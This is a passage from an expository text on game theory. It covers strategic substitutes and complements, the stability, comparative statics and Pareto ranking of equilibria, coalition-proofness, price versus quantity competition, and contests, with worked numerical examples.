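If each player has only one best response to any given actions by the others, two different equilibria can't have every player's action at least as high in one as in the other. Suppose x and y are equilibria and every player's action is at least as high in y as in x. Each player then faces actions at least as high in y as in x. Since best responses never rise when the others' actions rise, every player's action in y is at most as high as in x. So x and y are the same equilibrium.

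This argument can fail when a café is indifferent between opening and staying closed. Suppose there are only two cafés. Café 1 gains 1 from opening if café 2 is closed and 0 if it is open. Café 2 gains 2 from opening if café 1 is closed and 1 if it is open. Café 2 always opens, which leaves café 1 indifferent. One equilibrium has only café 2 open, and a higher one has both open, even though each café's gain strictly falls when the other opens.

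Roy and Sabarwal rule out such cases by assuming that best responses are "never increasing". This means that if some players' actions rise and nobody's fall, at least one player's best response must be strictly lower afterwards, whichever best responses are picked for each player before and after the change. Strictly decreasing best responses satisfy this condition, but so do some games in which one player's best response rises.

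In Roy and Sabarwal's example, two authors can each write a paper alone, and a research assistant can only help someone else finish one. Everyone involved in a finished paper shares the reward. The authors work less when others work more, since they are more likely to have to share. But as long as neither author works very hard, the assistant responds to more effort from them by working more, because the assistant needs one of them to succeed.

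A game with several equilibria therefore can't have a largest or smallest one, so the equilibria don't form a lattice. At most one equilibrium has everyone choosing the same action, because any two such combinations are comparable. In the game with g, that equilibrium is (½, ½).

Tarski's proof fails at its third step. The proof takes the least upper bound of the collection of combinations whose best responses lie at or above them. In the game with g, this collection contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the bound is (1, 1). But the best responses to (1, 1) are (0, 0), so (1, 1) isn't in the collection and isn't an equilibrium.

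### When only the total matters

A game with substitutes has a pure equilibrium, for any number of players, if the others' actions affect each player's payoff only through their sum. Such games are a special case of single-index games, in which the others' actions affect each player's payoff only through one number. Competition in output is an example, since a firm's profit depends on its rivals' total output but not on which of them produced it. The cafés around the square also play a single-index game, but their index gives the café before twice the weight of the café after, so it isn't a plain sum and a pure equilibrium isn't guaranteed.

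Suppose any number of cafés compete, and café i wants to be open exactly when at most k_i rivals are open. We can find an equilibrium by opening cafés in order from the largest k_i to the smallest, stopping at the first café whose k_i is less than the number already open. Every open café has a k_i at least as large as that of the last one to open, so none wants to close. Every other café has a k_i no larger than that of the café where we stopped, so none wants to open.

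Vives and Vravosinos state the general result for best responses that fall as the others' total rises and that meet a mild continuity condition. The economist William Novshek first noticed in 1985 that adding up actions in this way matters for existence, according to Kukushkin's *Cournot tâtonnement in aggregative games with monotone best responses* (2015). *Strategic complements and substitutes, and potential games*, by Dubey, Haimanko and Zapechelnyuk, extends the result to other ways of combining actions and also covers firms that can only produce whole units.

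The total has to be a single number. Kukushkin gives an example in which the total is a list of three numbers, one for each player, and each player either does nothing or adds one unit to their own number. Each player can then tell from the others' total who acted, and can respond to one particular player. Player 1 acts unless player 2 does, player 2 unless player 3 does, and player 3 unless player 1 does. As with the cafés around the square, there is no equilibrium.

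If best responses also have slopes above −1, the equilibrium is unique. A slope above −1 means that when the others' total falls, a player's action rises by less than the fall. Suppose there were two different equilibria, A and B, with B's total at least as high as A's. If a player acts higher in B, the others' total must be lower there by more than that player's increase. The overall total would then be lower in B, which is a contradiction. So nobody acts higher in B, and because B's total is at least as high, nobody acts lower either. In the game with g, the slope at ½ is −1.5, which allows three equilibria.

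### A unique equilibrium can be unstable

With complements, a unique pure equilibrium is also the only outcome that survives repeated elimination of dominated actions, and players who best-respond to recent play converge to it. With substitutes, neither result is guaranteed when there are three or more players.

In the quadratic game with c = −1/2, let each player's best response be 1 minus half of the others' total. Two players have a unique equilibrium at 2/3 each, and three have one at 1/2 each. Suppose everyone starts at 0 and all players best-respond at the same time:

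| Round | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0 |

With two players the actions converge to 2/3, but with three they alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The equilibrium is unique because the slope of −1/2 is above −1. The actions of three players still fail to converge because each player responds to two others who move together.

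As with complements, these rounds are also the steps of elimination. The first step rules out actions above 1, the best response to 0, the second rules out actions below the best response to 1, and so on. With two players, the bounds close in on 2/3. With three, the best response to the others choosing 1 is 0, so the second step eliminates nothing. Both 0 and 1 make sense for a player who expects the others to choose the opposite extreme.

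A single sequence of best responses is therefore enough to test for stability, as Roy and Sabarwal (2012) show in *Characterizing Stability Properties in Games with Strategic Substitutes*. In this sequence, players all start at their lowest (or highest) action and best-respond at the same time. If it converges, every process in which players adapt sensibly to recent play converges to the same equilibrium. The sequence converges exactly when the game is dominance-solvable, meaning that repeatedly eliminating dominated actions leaves only one outcome.

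*A fixed point characterization of the dominancesolvability of lattice games* (2007) gives a test that doesn't require following the sequence. A game with substitutes is dominance-solvable exactly when the best-response function applied twice has a single fixed point. The three-player example has at least three. Everyone choosing 1/2 is a fixed point because it is an equilibrium, and everyone choosing 0 and everyone choosing 1 are fixed points because the players return to where they started after two rounds.

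The order of moves also matters. If the three players start at 0 and take turns, they move to 1, 0.5 and 0.25 in the first round and to 0.625, 0.563 and 0.406 in the second, and their actions approach 1/2. Kukushkin proves that if each player's best response falls as the sum of the others' actions rises, players who take turns never cycle, so they must reach an equilibrium if each has finitely many actions.

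### What happens when payoffs change

With substitutes, raising one player's return to a higher action can lower another player's action. In the two-player quadratic game with c = −1/2, raising t_1 from 1 to 1.3 moves the equilibrium from (0.667, 0.667) to (1.067, 0.467). Player 1 first raises its action to 0.967, player 2 responds by lowering its action to 0.517, and player 1 then raises its action further. If we reverse the order of player 2's actions by writing z = 1 − x_2, then x_1 and z are complements, so both rise with t_1 and x_2 falls.

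The same argument applies to any bipartite network. Suppose three firms are in a row and each competes only with the firms next to it. If the first firm's return to producing more rises, it expands, its neighbour contracts and the third firm expands. With c = −1/4 and t_1 rising from 1 to 1.3, the outputs go from (0.857, 0.571, 0.857) to (1.179, 0.486, 0.879).

When a change raises the return to acting higher for several players at once, it directly makes each of them want to act higher. But the others also act higher, which makes each player want to act lower. If this indirect effect is stronger for some player, that player's action falls. Roy and Sabarwal's 2007 paper shows that this can't happen to everyone, because no new equilibrium lies below an old one. If nobody acted higher than before, each player would face actions no higher than before and have more reason to act high, so nobody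 would want to act lower.

Roy and Sabarwal (2010), in *Monotone Comparative Statics for Games With Strategic Substitutes*, give a condition under which nobody's action falls when payoffs change. Suppose everyone best-responds to the old equilibrium under the new payoffs, and then everyone best-responds to those responses. If nobody's second response is lower than their old equilibrium action, there is a new equilibrium in which everyone acts at least as high as before. Best responses to anything between the old equilibrium and the first responses stay in that range, so if they are continuous, the range contains an equilibrium.

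For example, suppose that t_1 rises by 0.3 and t_2 by 0.2 in the quadratic game. The first responses are (0.967, 0.867) and the second responses are (0.867, 0.717). Both second responses are above 0.667, so the condition holds, and the new equilibrium is (0.933, 0.733). If only t_1 rises, player 2's second response is 0.517, so the condition fails.

Roy and Sabarwal apply this to a government that subsidises two competing firms to raise both firms' output. Demand is linear, the firms have the same constant unit cost, and their best responses have a slope of −1/2. Both outputs rise only if each firm gets more than a third of the subsidy. A firm that gets exactly a third doesn't change its output, and one that gets less cuts its output, because its rival's expansion outweighs the effect of its own subsidy.

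In one tournament model, the contestants who succeed share a prize, and each contestant's effort equals their probability of success. Each contestant gains less from effort when others exert more, but a larger prize raises everyone's effort as long as nobody is certain to succeed, even if effort is harder for some contestants than for others.

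## When can the equilibria of a game with substitutes be Pareto-ranked?

In the previous section's two-player game with best responses 1 − g(x_j), the equilibria are (0, 1), (½, ½) and (1, 0). A player's payoff at a best response is half the square of that response, which gives:

| Equilibrium | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1/2 |
| (½, ½) | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| (1, 0) | 1/2 | 0 |

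Each player's best equilibrium is the other's worst, so no two equilibria are Pareto-ranked. Many, but not all, games with substitutes have this pattern. With two players, whether the equilibria can be Pareto-ranked depends on the signs of the two spillovers as well as the sign of the cross-partial.

### A rule for two players

Suppose two players each choose a single number, and each has a unique best response in every equilibrium. Let C be the sign of the cross-partial, which is the same for both players and for all actions. Let S_1 be the sign of the spillover on player 1, meaning the effect of player 2's action on player 1's payoff, and define S_2 likewise for player 2. S_1 and S_2 can differ, but each is the same for all actions, except that a spillover may be zero in places.

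Take two equilibria, y and z. Both players must act differently in them, since best responses are unique. Suppose that S_1 is positive and that player 2 acts higher in y. Then, as in the proof of Theorem 7,

u_1(y_1, y_2) > u_1(z_1, y_2) ≥ u_1(z_1, z_2)

The first inequality is strict because y_1 is player 1's only best response to y_2. So player 1 prefers the equilibrium in which player 2 takes the higher action. If S_1 is negative, player 1 prefers the equilibrium in which player 2 takes the lower action. The same goes for player 2, with S_2 in place of S_1.

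Let y be the equilibrium in which player 1 takes the higher action. Player 2 prefers y if S_2 is positive. Player 2's action is also higher in y if actions are complements and lower if they are substitutes, so player 1 prefers y if C and S_1 have the same sign. The players therefore strictly prefer the same equilibrium exactly when the product C·S_1·S_2 is positive, in which case any two equilibria are Pareto-ranked. If the product is negative, their preferences are opposed.

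The product doesn't depend on which end of a player's range we call high. If we reverse the order of player 2's actions, the cross-partial changes sign for both players, as Neary proves for games with two actions. S_1 also changes sign, because it measures the effect of player 2's action, but S_2 doesn't. Two of the three signs change, so the product stays the same. The product also stays the same if we reverse both players' orders, because S_1 and S_2 change sign and C doesn't.

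We can therefore always relabel the actions so that both spillovers are positive. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (2020) does this for two firms that compete in output, by treating the capacity that a firm leaves idle as its action. A firm benefits when its rival leaves more capacity idle, and idle capacities are strategic substitutes, just as outputs are. Once both spillovers are positive, the product is C, so the players rank the equilibria the same way if actions are complements and in opposite ways if they are substitutes.

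The rule gives the following results for some familiar games:

| Game | C | S_1 | S_2 | Product | Preferences between equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price competition | + | + | + | + | the same |
| Output competition | − | − | − | − | opposed |
| Public good | − | + | + | − | opposed |
| File formats | + | + | − | − | opposed |
| Working hours and days off | − | − | + | + | the same |

For price competition and file formats, the rule agrees with Theorem 7.

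The simplest versions of output competition have only one equilibrium, so the rule has nothing to compare. But suppose that the price is 12 minus the two firms' combined sales, and that a firm has to pay a fixed cost of 12 if it produces anything. A firm that produces does best to sell half of what its rival leaves of the 12, and its revenue is the square of that amount. There are three equilibria:

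| Outputs | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 24 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| (0, 6) | 0 | 24 |

The two firms earn a total of 24 when one is alone in the market and 8 when they share it. But the firm that stays out earns nothing, so the equilibrium with the higher total doesn't Pareto-dominate the other.

With a public good, each player prefers the other to pay. Suppose a flood wall h metres high is worth 4√h to each of two neighbours and costs 1 per metre. Each neighbour wants to build until the wall is 4 metres high, so every way of sharing out those 4 metres is an equilibrium, and in each one the wall is worth 8 to both neighbours. Their payoffs are (4, 8) if neighbour 1 pays for everything, (6, 6) if they share the cost equally, and (8, 4) if neighbour 2 pays for everything.

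In the last row of the table, two business partners' efforts on a joint project complement each other. One partner chooses how many hours to work and the other how many days to take off. More days off make the first partner's hours less productive, so the actions are substitutes. Days off also hurt the first partner, while more hours help the second. If there are several equilibria, both partners prefer the one with the most hours and the fewest days off.

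Suppose we add 2·x_2 to player 1's payoff in the game from the start of this section. The spillover on player 1 was never below −1.5, so it is now always positive, while the spillover on player 2 is still negative or zero. The equilibria stay the same, because the new term doesn't affect player 1's best response. The equilibrium payoffs become (2, 1/2) at (0, 1), (9/8, 1/8) at (½, ½) and (1/2, 0) at (1, 0). Both players now like the equilibrium (0, 1) best and (1, 0) least.

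A two-player game with substitutes can therefore have Pareto-ranked equilibria only if one player benefits from the other's action but harms the other with their own. Reversing the order on one player's actions turns any such game into a game with complements in which both spillovers have the same sign, so Theorem 7 applies.

The same trick works on bipartite networks. Take the four households in a row who can each buy a ladder or borrow one from next door, and suppose that having the use of a ladder is worth 5 and buying one costs 2:

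| Households that buy | Household 1 | Household 2 | Household 3 | Household 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

If not buying is the higher action for households 2 and 4, the game has complements. Households 1 and 3 then have negative spillovers, because their neighbours' higher action is not buying a ladder, while households 2 and 4 have positive spillovers. By Theorem 7, the largest equilibrium, in which households 1 and 3 buy, is the best for households 2 and 4 and the worst for households 1 and 3. The payoffs in the table match this ranking, with some ties.

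Everyone on a bipartite network would prefer the same equilibrium if higher actions by the first group helped the second group and higher actions by the second group hurt the first. Reversing the order of the second group's actions would then make every spillover positive.

### Many players and a single index

Order reversal doesn't help with three players who all affect one another, but we can still rule out a ranking in many of these games. Quartieri and Shinohara (2015), in *Coalition-proofness in a class of games with strategic substitutes*, consider single-index games that meet three conditions:

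- Each player's index never falls when another player acts higher. Different players can have different indices.
- The spillovers have one sign. If each player's own action stays fixed, either a higher index never lowers anyone's payoff or it never raises anyone's payoff.
- Actions are substitutes. When a player's index rises, none of the new best responses is higher than any of the old ones.

They prove that in such a game no equilibrium strongly Pareto-dominates another, meaning that the players never all strictly prefer one equilibrium to another.

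To see why, take positive spillovers and suppose that every player strictly prefers equilibrium x to equilibrium y. The proof has three steps:

- Every player must have a higher index in x. If player i didn't, they could choose x_i when the others act as in y and get at least as much as in x. But y_i is a best response to y, so player i would get at least as much in y as in x, which contradicts the assumption.
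- Since actions are substitutes and every index is higher in x, nobody acts higher in x than in y.
- If nobody acts higher in x, no index can be higher in x, which contradicts the first step.

With negative spillovers, every player must have a lower index in x, so nobody acts lower there, and no index can be lower.

The last two steps don't use payoffs. They show that one equilibrium can't give every player a higher index than another does, whatever the spillovers. Shinohara (2020), in *Coalitional equilibria in non-cooperative games with strategic substitutes*, traces the whole result to this fact. The first step doesn't assume substitutes, and with complements it causes no contradiction, because players with higher indices want to choose higher actions, which raises the others' indices.

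One equilibrium can have a much higher total payoff than another without Pareto-dominating it. Suppose one household in the ladder game lives next door to ten others, none of which are next door to each other. Each household's index is the number of ladders next door. In one equilibrium, the household in the middle buys a ladder and the other ten borrow it, so it gets 3 and they get 5 each. In the other, the ten households all buy and the one in the middle borrows, so it gets 5 and they get 3 each. The payoffs add up to 53 in the first equilibrium and 35 in the second. Ten of the eleven households prefer the first, but the household in the middle prefers the second.

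The theorem does not rule out one equilibrium being better for some players and equally good for the rest, which can happen when a player is indifferent. In the previous section's example with two cafés, café 1 gets 0 in both equilibria, while café 2 gets 2 if it opens alone and 1 if both open. The equilibrium in which only café 2 opens therefore Pareto-dominates the other, although not strongly.

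If best responses are unique, even this kind of ranking is impossible. Suppose that spillovers are positive and that everyone gets at least as much in equilibrium x as in equilibrium y. A player whose index is higher in x acts no higher there, because actions are substitutes. Any other player would get at least as much by choosing x_i in y as they get in x, which is at least what they get in y. So x_i is also a best response to y, and by uniqueness it equals y_i. Since nobody acts higher in x, no index is higher there. The second case therefore applies to every player, and x and y are the same equilibrium.

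Quartieri and Shinohara show that when there are ties, some equilibria are still not Pareto-dominated by others, depending on how the players break the ties. With negative spillovers, no other equilibrium Pareto-dominates one in which every player chooses their lowest best response. In the café example, café 1 stays closed in such an equilibrium.

### Where the single index matters

With three or more players, substitutes and spillovers of one sign aren't enough on their own. Suppose that three players each choose 0 or 1, and that their payoffs are:

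u_1 = 8x_2 + 4x_3 + x_1·(2 − x_2 − 3x_3)

u_2 = 8x_1 + 4x_3 + x_2·(2 − x_1 − 3x_3)

u_3 = 4x_1 + 4x_2 + x_3·(2 − 2x_1 − 2x_2)

The bracket in each payoff is the player's gain from choosing 1 instead of 0. It falls whenever another player switches to 1, so actions are strategic substitutes. Every spillover is positive. For example, when player 3 switches to 1, player 1's payoff rises by 4 if player 1 is choosing 0 and by 1 if player 1 is choosing 1.

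There are two equilibria:

| Equilibrium | Gain from choosing 1 (players 1, 2, 3) | Payoffs (players 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1, 1, −2 | 9, 9, 8 |
| (0, 0, 1) | −1, −1, 2 | 4, 4, 2 |

In each of them, the players with a positive gain choose 1 and those with a negative gain choose 0, so nobody wants to switch. All three players strictly prefer (1, 1, 0).

The ranking is possible because players 2 and 3 affect player 1's payoff and incentives in different proportions. In the move from (0, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 0), player 1 gains more from player 2's action than it loses from player 3's withdrawal. But player 3's withdrawal also raises player 1's incentive to act by more than player 2's action lowers it. So the others' changes can leave player 1 better off and still make it want to choose a higher action.

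In a single-index game that meets the theorem's conditions, these two things can't happen together. Here we could give each combination of the others' actions its own index, such as 2x_2 + x_3 for player 1, and player 1's payoff would then depend on their actions only through that index. But the theorem also requires that a higher index raise player 1's payoff and not raise player 1's best response. Player 1 benefits more when only player 2 acts than when only player 3 does, so the index must be higher in the first case. Player 1's best response should then be no higher in that case, but it is 1 when only player 2 acts and 0 when only player 3 does.

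### Agreements that players would keep

When a game has several equilibria, players who can talk to each other might agree on one of them. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) uses this idea to define a stricter kind of equilibrium. Players can discuss their plans freely but can't make binding commitments, so an agreement must be one they would keep voluntarily. It must be a Nash equilibrium, or somebody would break it alone. Even then, a group of players may be able to break it together and all benefit.

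An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group can gain by a deviation that its own members would stick to. Whether they would stick to it is defined recursively. A single player would stick to a deviation if it is a best response. A larger group would stick to a deviation only if no smaller group within it would gain by a further deviation that the smaller group's members would stick to.

In the stag hunt, two hare hunters can agree to hunt stag, which raises their payoffs from 3 to 4, and neither then wants to go back to hunting hare. So the equilibrium in which both hunt hare isn't coalition-proof. In the prisoner's dilemma, two defectors would both gain by agreeing to cooperate, but each would then do better by defecting, so mutual defection is coalition-proof.

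With complements, coalition-proofness can select a single equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Strongly Coalition-Proof Equilibria in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, show that if each player's payoff rises with the others' actions, only the largest equilibrium satisfies a strong version of coalition-proofness. If each player's payoff falls with the others' actions, only the smallest equilibrium does.

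When spillovers are positive, the largest equilibrium survives deviations by groups. Suppose a group deviates while everyone else's actions stay fixed. The members will stick to the deviation only if their new actions are an equilibrium among themselves. The game within the group also has complements, and its largest equilibrium is the members' original actions. If it had a higher one, all players' best responses to those higher actions and the others' fixed actions would lie at or above them, and by Tarski's construction the whole game would have an equilibrium above its largest one. So the members could only move to lower actions, and by the argument behind Theorem 7 none of them would gain.

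If every player strictly prefers the largest equilibrium, all the players would leave any other equilibrium together. Quartieri (2013), in *Coalition-proofness under weak and strong Pareto dominance*, studies when the coalition-proof equilibrium is unique if some players might be indifferent.

Every Nash equilibrium of a single-index game with substitutes and spillovers of one sign is coalition-proof. If a group deviates while the others keep their actions fixed, its members are playing a smaller game of the same type, and the original equilibrium is also an equilibrium of this smaller game. By the theorem, they can't all strictly prefer another equilibrium of the smaller game. A deviation that benefits all of them is therefore not an equilibrium of that game, so some member would want to break it.

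For example, the two firms with fixed costs each earn 4 when they sell 4 units each. If they agreed to sell 3 each, they would earn 6 each. But a firm whose rival sells 3 does best to sell 4.5, which earns it 8.25, so neither would keep to the agreement. They could also move to an equilibrium in which only one firm sells, but the other would refuse because it would earn nothing.

In *On the coalition-proofness of the Pareto frontier*, Yi (1999) studied games in which each player's payoff depends on the others' actions only through their sum and is strictly concave in the player's own action. Yi proved that an equilibrium of such a game is coalition-proof if no other equilibrium Pareto-dominates it. In *Coalition-proof Nash Equilibrium of Aggregative Games*, Shinohara (2009) pointed out that no equilibrium of these games Pareto-dominates another. Quartieri and Shinohara extended this to games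 with other indices of the others' actions in place of the sum.

Yi also stated the result for three-player games without a single index, but Quartieri and Shinohara give a counterexample. Two of its players want to match each other, and Yi's condition on substitutes holds only vacuously. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. It is not coalition-proof, because if the third player keeps choosing 0, the other two both gain by moving to 1 together, and neither then wants to move back.

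In the three-player game with payoffs (9, 9, 8) and (4, 4, 2), coalition-proofness rules out the equilibrium (0, 0, 1). All three players gain by moving together to (1, 1, 0), and no pair can then both gain by deviating further.

Restrictions on who can talk to whom may also affect which equilibria are coalition-proof. Milgrom and Roberts (1996), in *Coalition-Proofness and Correlation with Arbitrary Communication Possibilities*, model such restrictions by specifying which groups can plan a deviation, and which smaller groups can then plan another. Shinohara proves that the restrictions make no difference in games with substitutes where only the sum of the others' actions matters and spillovers have one sign. In these games, no group can gain by a deviation that its members would stick to.

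We can rule out some of the equilibria in these games only if we count deviations that members might not stick to. Shinohara (2020) considers a weaker test, which a deviation passes if no member would rather go back to their old action, even if some other action would be better still. In his example, two players each choose a number from 0 to 5.6, and each is worse off when the other's number is higher. The best response to s is 10 − s if s is above 4.4, and 5.6 otherwise. Every pair of numbers between 4.4 and 5.6 that adds up to 10 is an equilibrium.

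At (5, 5) each player gets 6. If both drop to 0, each gets 10. A player who then went back to 5 would get about 9.89, so neither goes back, and the weaker test rules out (5, 5). But (0, 0) isn't an equilibrium, because a player who moved alone to 5.6 would get about 10.02. The test doesn't rule out (4.4, 5.6), because player 2 would want to go back to 5.6 if both players dropped to 0, and every other joint move that benefits both players also leaves at least one of them wanting to go back.

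Shinohara doubts that this is a good way to choose between equilibria. He thinks a group's agreement should at least be one that no single member wants to break, and the move from (5, 5) to (0, 0) fails this requirement. Even the weaker test rules out nothing if any player who is willing to choose the lower of two actions strictly prefers it once their index rises. The example doesn't meet this condition, because a player can be indifferent between two actions, such as 5.2 and 5.4, both before and after the other player chooses a higher action.

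## What if the sign differs between players, changes with the actions, or depends on the description?

Most of the results so far assume that the cross-partial has the same sign for every player and every combination of actions. In many games it doesn't, and in some markets the sign depends on whether we describe the firms as choosing prices or quantities.

### Prices or quantities

Suppose two firms with no costs sell similar products. At prices p_1 and p_2, firm 1 sells q_1 = 1 − p_1 + ½p_2 units, and firm 2 sells q_2 = 1 − p_2 + ½p_1.

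If the firms choose prices, the cross-partial is ½ and prices are strategic complements, as in the first section's example of price competition. Firm 1's best response is ½ + p_2/4, and in equilibrium both firms charge 2/3 and earn 0.444.

Now suppose that the firms choose quantities and prices adjust until everything is sold. Solving the two demand equations for the prices gives

p_1 = 2 − (4/3)q_1 − (2/3)q_2

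Firm 1's profit is q_1 times this price, so the cross-partial is −2/3 and quantities are strategic substitutes. Each firm sells 0.6 units at a price of 0.8 and earns 0.48. If the firms maximised their joint profit, each would charge 1 and earn 0.5.

Demand is the same in both games, but each firm takes its rival's price as fixed in one and its rival's quantity as fixed in the other. If firm 1 cuts its price by 0.1 and firm 2's price stays the same, firm 1 sells 0.1 more units. If firm 2's quantity stays the same instead, firm 2 has to cut its price by 0.05 to keep its customers, and firm 1 sells only 0.075 more units. Undercutting is less profitable when firms choose quantities, so prices end up higher. Switching from prices to quantities produces a different game with a different equilibrium, whereas reversing the order of a player's actions only renames them.

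Singh and Vives (1984), in *Price and Quantity Competition in a Differentiated Duopoly*, asked which game firms would choose to play. In their model, each firm commits either to a price, supplying whatever customers want at that price, or to a quantity, which it sells for whatever price it can get. With the demand above, the profits of firms 1 and 2 are:

| | Firm 2 sets a price | Firm 2 sets a quantity |
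|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 sets a price** | 0.444, 0.444 | 0.444, 0.479 |
| **Firm 1 sets a quantity** | 0.479, 0.444 | 0.480, 0.480 |

Each firm earns more by setting a quantity than by setting a price, whatever the other does. Singh and Vives show that this holds whenever the goods are substitutes, and that setting a price is better when they are complements. Changing +½ to −½ in both demand equations makes the goods complements, so prices become strategic substitutes and quantities become strategic complements. Each firm then earns 0.16 if both set prices and 0.148 if both set quantities.

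Monaco and Sabarwal (2012) point out in *Monotone Comparative Statics in Games with both Strategic Complements and Strategic Substitutes* that if one firm sets a price and the other a quantity, the firms' cross-partials have opposite signs. With the original demand, the price-setter's cross-partial is −½ and the quantity-setter's is ½. The price-setter charges less when its rival sells more, and the quantity-setter sells more when its rival charges more.

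Firms in Singh and Vives's model must commit in advance to setting a price or a quantity. *Price Competition vs. Quantity Competition* (1985) studies firms that choose the type of action and its level at the same time. Given the rival's choice, a firm faces a single demand curve and can reach the same point on it by setting either price or quantity. Each firm is therefore indifferent between the two, and all four cells of the table are equilibria.

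The comparison is also less clear with more than two firms. Häckner (2000), in *A Note on Price and Quantity Competition in Differentiated Oligopolies*, finds that high-quality firms may then earn more under price competition even if the goods are substitutes. If the goods are complements and differ greatly in quality, price competition may lead to higher prices than quantity competition.

### Contests

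In a contest, the sign depends on who is ahead. Suppose two players compete for a prize worth V, and player i wins with probability x_i/(x_i + x_j), where x_i is their effort. If each unit of effort costs 1, player i's payoff is V·x_i/(x_i + x_j) − x_i, and the cross-partial is

V·(x_i − x_j)/(x_i + x_j)³

This is positive if player i is ahead and negative if player i is behind. When the player behind works harder, the contest becomes closer, so the leader's extra effort makes more difference to the result. When the leader works harder, the contest becomes more one-sided, so the other player's extra effort makes less difference.

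The best response is √(V·x_j) − x_j as long as x_j is below V. With V = 100, it is:

| Other player's effort | 1 | 4 | 9 | 25 | 49 | 64 | 81 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 9 | 16 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 16 | 9 | 0 |

Each player's best response rises with the other's effort until the two efforts are equal, and then falls. In equilibrium both players choose 25, where the cross-partial is zero.

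Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, studied what happens when one player can commit to an effort before the other chooses. The favourite, meaning the player more likely to win, commits to more effort than in the equilibrium without commitment, and the underdog commits to less. Suppose that the prize is worth 75 to player 1 and 50 to player 2, which makes player 1 the favourite:

| Who commits first | Player 1's effort | Player 2's effort | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
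|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 12 | 27 | 8 |
| Player 1 | 28.1 | 9.4 | 28.1 | 3.1 |
| Player 2 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 33.3 | 8.3 |

Each player's effort reduces the other's chance of winning, so each wants the other to work less. The favourite achieves this by working harder, because efforts are substitutes for the underdog, while the underdog achieves it by working less, because efforts are complements for the favourite. Both are better off when the underdog commits first than when nobody does.

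*Log-Supermodular Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2024) shows that the same pattern holds in a large family of two-player contests in which effort and luck determine performance and the best performance wins. The players can differ in how much they value the prize or in their cost of effort, but they must turn effort into performance in the same way. Two salespeople don't meet this condition if sales fluctuate more in one's region than in the other's, and their efforts may then not be complements for the favourite.

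### When the sign holds only in places

If a payoff has a single interior peak, the sign of the cross-partial can change away from the peak without affecting how the player responds. In a model of crime that Monaco and Sabarwal use, the police choose an intensity of enforcement x, and a criminal who chooses an amount of crime y gets √y/(2 + x·y). The cross-partial is negative only if x·y is below 6. But the criminal's best response is y = 2/x, where x·y = 2, so the cross-partial is negative there and crime always falls as enforcement rises.

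In a contest, the sign also changes along the best response, but the slopes at an equilibrium still determine how players respond to small changes and whether the equilibrium is stable. When the prize is worth 75 to player 1 and 50 to player 2, player 1's best response has a slope of 1/4 at the equilibrium and player 2's has a slope of −1/6. If the prize becomes worth only 40 to player 2, player 2's effort falls from 12 to 9.1, and player 1 responds by cutting effort from 18 to 17. If the prize becomes worth 90 to player 1 instead, player 1's effort rises to 20.7, and player 2 responds by cutting effort to 11.5.

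A sign that holds only near one equilibrium doesn't guarantee that there is a largest and a smallest equilibrium, and Theorem 7 can't rank two equilibria if complements fail somewhere between them. However, the theorems apply to a smaller range of actions if the sign is constant within it and best responses never leave it. In the contest, if player 1's effort is between 12.5 and 18.75 and player 2's is between 11.8 and 12.5, their best responses are also in these ranges. Everywhere inside these ranges, efforts are complements for player 1 and substitutes for player 2.

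### Players of both kinds

Matching pennies is the standard example of a game in which the players have opposite signs. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins a penny from the second if the coins match and loses one if they don't. With tails as the higher action, the first player's gain from choosing tails over heads rises when the second switches to tails, while the second player's gain falls when the first does. There is no pure equilibrium, because one player always wants to switch. Reversing the order of one player's actions changes both signs, so they remain opposite.

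If two players have opposite signs, unique best responses and actions that are single numbers, the game has at most one pure equilibrium, so there is nothing to rank. Suppose there were two, and the player with substitutes acted higher in one of them. The player with complements would then act at least as high there as in the other. But a player with substitutes who faces an action at least as high wouldn't choose a higher one.

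With more players, there can be several equilibria. Monaco and Sabarwal (2015), in *Games with strategic complements and substitutes*, prove that if even one player has a unique best response that strictly falls whenever the others' actions rise, no equilibrium has every player acting at least as high as in a different equilibrium, however the other players respond. Call that player A, and suppose every player acted at least as high in equilibrium y as in a different equilibrium x. If any of the others acted higher in y, A would act strictly lower there, which is a contradiction. If none of them did, A would have the same best response in both, so x and y would be the same equilibrium.

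For example, suppose two food stalls on a square each want to open on Sundays only if the other does. A resident spends five hours on a balcony overlooking the square if both stalls are closed, three if one is open and one if both are. There are two equilibria, one with both stalls closed and the resident outside for five hours, and one with both open and the resident outside for one. The stalls' actions are higher in the second equilibrium and the resident's is lower, so the two aren't comparable. They would be if the resident instead ran a shop that opened for longer when the stalls were open.

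Equilibria that aren't comparable can still be Pareto-ranked. Suppose both stall owners earn more when both stalls are open. If the noise bothers the resident, the stall owners and the resident prefer different equilibria. But if the resident owns the square and the rent from the stalls more than makes up for the noise, all three prefer the equilibrium with the stalls open. Theorem 7 covers neither case, so we have to compare the payoffs directly.

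Two players can also have several equilibria if one of them switches between complements and substitutes. In one of Monaco and Sabarwal's examples, an established firm competes in output with a new one, and the established firm's output affects the new firm's costs. The established firm's best response is 4 − x_2/2. The new firm's is 6 + x_1 + 3x_1² − 2x_1³, or 0 if that is negative, so it rises until x_1 is about 1.15 and then falls. There are three equilibria:

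| Outputs | Established firm's profit | New firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 7) | 0.125 | 24.5 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | 8 |
| (4, 0) | 8 | 0 |

The established firm meets the theorem's condition, so no equilibrium is above another. The equilibria aren't Pareto-ranked either, because the firms' preferences are opposed.

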